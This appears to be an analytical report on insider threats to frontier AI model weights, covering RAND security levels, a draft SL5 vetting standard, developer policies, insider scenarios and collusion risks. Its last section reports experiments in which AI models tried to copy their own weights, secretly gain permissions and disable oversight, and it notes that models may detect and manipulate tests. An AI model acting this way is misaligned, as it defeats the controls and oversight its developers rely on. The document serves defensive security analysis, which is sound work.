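Most clearance holders know nothing that a foreign government would pay much for. The few people who can copy a frontier model are much more attractive targets, and a foreign intelligence service could study each of them. If it approached all 50 and had a one-in-seventy chance of success with each, it would have about an even chance of recruiting at least one.

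Recruitment may also be easier than staff expect. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for or what they want. They can tell an employee who favours openness that the model belongs to the public, or tell one who fears rapid progress that a leak would slow it down. They can also start with a small favour, such as copying a harmless file, and then threaten to expose the employee unless the favours continue. An honest employee could be compromised before realising a foreign government is involved.

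There are also reasons to expect a lower rate than at Los Alamos. Several of the atomic spies sympathised with a wartime ally, and the project hired in a hurry. A laboratory could choose its 50 people carefully from colleagues it has known for years. But the Los Alamos figure counts only known spies, and the rate among soldiers with technical training was higher, at just over 0.1 percent.

Four cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and nobody has data on people with access to frontier weights. The table is more useful for comparing teams of different sizes than for predicting what will happen in any one laboratory.

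### RAND's measures against insiders

RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 should stop, although it considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. Its measures against them begin at SL3, and each higher level keeps everything from the levels below:

| Level | Access to the weights | Staff and associates | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | A few restricted storage systems; software that makes copying difficult; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions | Insider-threat programme; a way for staff to report risks | Elite outside team that tests insider threats and can see the system's design and code |
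| SL4 | Isolated storage; no unauthorised devices; hardware protection for logs | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors and others with influence | Repeated attempts to steal the weights, both manual and automated |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Active search for unknown flaws |

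Vetting investors addresses a threat that ordinary clearance checks would miss. An investor could push the laboratory into a partnership that gives another organisation legitimate access to its systems, and the employee who grants that access would be following instructions.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access must fall to the low tens. RAND proposes restricting what people with access can do, so that a large research team can use the model but few people can copy it.

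RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers may be less independent against an insider than against an outside hacker. If the same administrator can change the network limit, edit the permissions and delete the logs, three layers depend on one person's honesty. A laboratory therefore has to count the people an insider would need to fool or recruit, as well as the technical barriers.

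These recommendations rest on expert judgement, and only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats. Opinions on the highest security levels varied widely. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which would be most effective.

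### Vetting levels and custodians in the SL5 draft

The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access to weight custodian. It requires everyone to fill out a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. For the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. Staff at the lowest level repeat the screening every 18 months, and custodians every 13. Cleared government contractors, by comparison, update their questionnaires every five years, though automated checks continue in between.

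The obligations also increase with each level. From the third level, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must give notice of travel. Custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the laboratory.

Everyone except custodians, including visiting technicians and staff at the second-highest level, must have a custodian beside them in the secure areas, and the laboratory logs what they do there. At least two authorised people must be in these areas at all times. At least one custodian must take part in authorising any operation on the weights.

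These rules set a minimum size for the team. A site that needs two custodians around the clock has to cover 336 staff-hours a week, which takes at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays, sickness and escorting repair staff. Three such sites would need close to 30 people, so a laboratory that spread its models across many data centres would struggle to keep its team in the low tens.

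Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt it would be enough against a top intelligence service. Private investigators can use only records lawfully available to them. The draft leaves open whether laboratories will need classified contracts, information from government agencies or new legal powers. It also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the closest monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

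### What developers say they do now

Anthropic has changed its position on insiders twice since early 2025. At that time, its policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for its more dangerous models and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people whom a foreign government has recruited or put under pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Because the company's definition of "sophisticated" covers anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights, ASL-3 no longer had to stop the people best placed to steal them. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its public record of changes to the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic also said that it would keep improving its defences against more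 sophisticated insiders.

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company completely rewrote in February, does not repeat the exclusion. The company's record of the next three revisions, up to May 2026, lists no change to the treatment of insiders. But in the rewritten policy, the company mostly promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which it did not design to stop insiders with access to the weights. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that it still could not stop such insiders.

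The 2026 policy sets a higher goal for AI that can automate research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such AI be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to cover everyone up to the chief executive. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomes the recommendation and reads the policy as now requiring protection against insiders. That reading seems too generous given Anthropic's caveat.

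For that stage, the company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic's earlier, non-binding plans, published in October 2024, included several clearance levels for staff, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and decoy files that look like weights. A decoy should produce few false alarms, because honest staff have no reason to open it, but it would work less well against the administrator who installed it.

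Other companies have taken part in the work on SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former one from Google DeepMind, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft. Taking part also doesn't show which of the draft's measures a company has adopted.

The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3. That level should stop disgruntled employees, so the rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission about insiders who have access to the weights. The post also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access granted to a contractor. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but a laboratory that counts only its own employees as insiders will overlook contractors and the staff of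 companies that host its models, who may also have useful access.

### A planted agent

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff and adopts nearly all these measures. Fifty people have some access to the systems that hold the weights, and about a dozen of them are custodians. Hardware limits how much data can leave, guards search people at the door, and only approved AI chips can decrypt the weights.

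A foreign intelligence service trying to place an agent in a laboratory must first get the agent past screening. Provided that the laboratory gives no interim access to the weights, screening is the best time to stop the theft, because the agent already has something to hide. But the service can try again. If screening stops seven out of ten agents and the service sends three, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one gets in.

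RAND notes that a state doesn't have to train each agent for a particular company, because many organisations select for similar qualities. An agent who began a machine learning career years ago for another purpose could apply to whichever laboratory later became important. They might have a real doctorate, honest references and little recent contact with the foreign intelligence service.

Once hired, the agent would probably work as a researcher and use the model through software that does not expose the weights. To get a custodian's job, they would have to earn the laboratory's trust and pass deeper screening, which might take years. That would give the FBI time to learn about the agent from a source inside the foreign service. Meanwhile, the agent could pass on algorithmic insights, which the controls on large files would not stop.

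The main remaining danger is a patient agent who becomes a custodian and then finds a careless colleague to approve a transfer. An intelligence service could also place someone at a company that repairs the servers. Escorts would limit what a visiting technician could do, but only if they understood the work well enough to recognise an unnecessary step.

### An employee who turns after years

The second insider joined honestly six years ago and is now a custodian. At a conference, the custodian meets a consultant who pays well for general advice, then asks for an unimportant internal document, and later threatens to tell the laboratory about it.

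The best chance to intervene comes after the first unusual request, when the employee has done little wrong and might still report the request. Security training that describes this method of recruitment could help employees recognise it. The laboratory would also have to make reporting safe, because an employee who expects to be fired for handing over the first document will be easier to blackmail.

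Continuous vetting might reveal unexplained money, but the consultant could delay payment or use an account abroad. Rules on reporting foreign contacts would not help if the consultant claimed to work for an American investor. If both measures fail, the laboratory depends mainly on controls at the moment of the theft. The second custodian has to approve the request, the data cap makes an unnoticed network transfer very slow, and guards may find a drive.

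An employee whose job includes sending the model to a new data centre could get around several of these controls at once. The colleague who approves the request would see a genuine work order, and the guards would expect a drive to leave. Encrypting the file so that only the chips at its destination can read it would make a diverted drive useless. Someone other than the employee would have to check that every chip authorised to read the file belongs to the laboratory, because a thief could otherwise add their own machine.

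### An administrator acting from conviction

The third insider is an administrator who thinks the public should have the model. This person wants no money and has no foreign contacts, so financial checks and informants abroad will reveal nothing, and the threat of prison may not deter them.

A trustworthy way to raise concerns might prevent some of these leaks. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from voicing safety concerns in public. These measures could help someone who believes the company is breaking its own rules, but they offer little to someone who accepts that it is following them and thinks no private company should control such a model.

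The programme therefore has to rely mainly on technical limits. Acting alone, the administrator must not be able to raise the hardware cap, approve their own software or change the logs. If they write a program that copies the weights, someone else must review and sign it before it can run. This review can stop a theft before it happens, but the reviewer could miss a few harmful lines among thousands of ordinary ones.

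Emergencies are also dangerous because people tend to relax controls to get a system working again. An administrator could wait for a failure, or cause one, and ask for temporary permission to bypass the normal controls. At SL5, RAND would have the laboratory put security ahead of availability, even if that stops engineers from connecting an outside device to fix an urgent fault. A company losing money every minute would find that hard to accept. An administrator acting out of conviction would also find an accomplice more easily, since colleagues in the same field may share the same views.

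### Careless approval and collusion

Two-party authorisation would make a large difference if insiders were rare and acted independently. With p at 0.1 percent, a team of 50 has a 5 percent chance of containing at least one insider but only a 0.12 percent chance of containing at least two. Among 1,000 people, the chance of at least two is 26 percent, so a second signature protects the weights much better if few people are allowed to give one.

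The two insiders would also have to find each other. Approaching a colleague is risky, though perhaps less than it should be, since none of the colleagues Clyde Conrad invited into his scheme reported him. John Walker reduced the risk by recruiting people he already had reason to trust. If an insider had a one-in-ten chance of recruiting the right colleague, the 5 percent risk would fall to 0.5 percent, about four times the figure for independent insiders.

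Honest colleagues who approve malicious requests by mistake may be a bigger problem than collusion. If an approver who has seen hundreds of routine requests accepts one in five malicious ones, the 5 percent risk falls only to 1 percent, even if nobody colludes.

Choosing approvers at random would reduce both dangers. If an insider has one accomplice among 49 possible approvers, a request will reach that accomplice only about 2 percent of the time. The rest of the time it will go to someone honest who might ask questions. With only a dozen custodians, the chance of reaching an accomplice among the other 11 rises to 9 percent, and it is higher still on a night shift with two or three people. Cutting the number of custodians therefore reduces the chance that one is disloyal but makes it easier for two disloyal ones to work together.

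The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes security standards for federal agencies, advises organisations to consider rotating authorisation duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Thiergart and colleagues quote this advice, but their draft sets no further rules against collusion. A laboratory could also require the second approver to come from a different team, so that neither approver answers to the other. Otherwise a manager, or the chief executive, could pressure a junior custodian into approving a request.

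Even two genuine accomplices would face the hardware cap, the searches and the encryption. They could defeat all of these controls only if their combined permissions covered them. The laboratory should therefore give different people control over the weights, the keys, the software approvals and the logs, so that two weight custodians who removed a file couldn't decrypt it.

### Testing the programme

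The only way to learn how often custodians approve bad requests is to send them some. A security team could insert false requests for access to a decoy file and record how many the custodians refuse. If they refused all of the first 20, the true approval rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 refusals in a row, or about ten months of daily tests. Custodians who expected the tests might also become more careful.

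Outside testers can try the whole route an insider would take, starting with an engineer's account and badge and attempting to get a dummy file the size of the model out of the laboratory. The laboratory would measure how far they got and how long it took someone to respond. This exercise is good for finding technical gaps but less useful for testing recruitment, because a tester can't ethically threaten an employee's family or spend years building a friendship.

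It also matters whether the certifier is independent of the company. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a company's own security chief or site security manager would certify that its facilities meet the standard, and they list the value of this self-certification as an open question. A government agency certifying a secure facility has less interest than the company's own staff in whether a product launches on time.

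Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers examine its risk reports, with access to nearly everything it removes from the public versions. These reviews are mandatory only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Reviewers could see caveats that the public can't, but reading a description of a control is a much weaker test than trying to defeat it.

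### AI agents with access

Some insiders will be AI agents. Developers increasingly give AI models tools, accounts and tasks to carry out with little supervision. An agent that maintains a developer's software could have access that a human spy would spend years trying to get. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, generating data and similar work. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous goals of its own, and relied on monitoring, security controls and audits of its behaviour.

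Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that government agencies should treat such models as potential insiders. Models already run on classified American military networks, yet most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or personnel. In experiments, models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, secretly gain permissions and disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it may not occur in normal use. Their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is too strong, because several controls work very differently on models and people.

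Officials would learn almost nothing about a model from a clearance investigation, because a model has no debts, relatives or travel history to examine. But a laboratory can test a model with thousands of simulated temptations, which it could never do with an employee. The results are reliable only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

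Copies of a model are also much more alike than colleagues are. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a malicious insider, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that a particular model would steal its own weights when given the opportunity, most likely none of 1,000 identical copies would, but if one would, all of them could. Different instructions and tasks would make the copies behave somewhat differently, so the real risk lies between these extremes.

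Under two-party authorisation, an agent's request should not go to another copy of the same model for approval, because both copies might make the same mistake or pursue the same unwanted goal. A human approver avoids this problem but may be unable to keep up with an agent that makes hundreds of requests a day. The laboratory could let agents do routine work without approval and require two people to approve anything that touches the weights or the keys.

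An insider might also ask an AI agent with broader permissions to fetch a file that their own account can't open, much as Snowden used other people's credentials. The agent should therefore have no more access than the person instructing it, and the logs should record who that person was.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend realistic tests before deployment, continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and further controls in case a model evades both. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) also draws on the methods organisations use to manage human insiders. Thiergart and colleagues recognise models that try to steal their own weights as a distinct insider threat, but leave specific measures for a later version. They expect many defences against foreign states to help against such models. For example, a hardware cap on outgoing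 data slows a transfer whether a person or a model started it.
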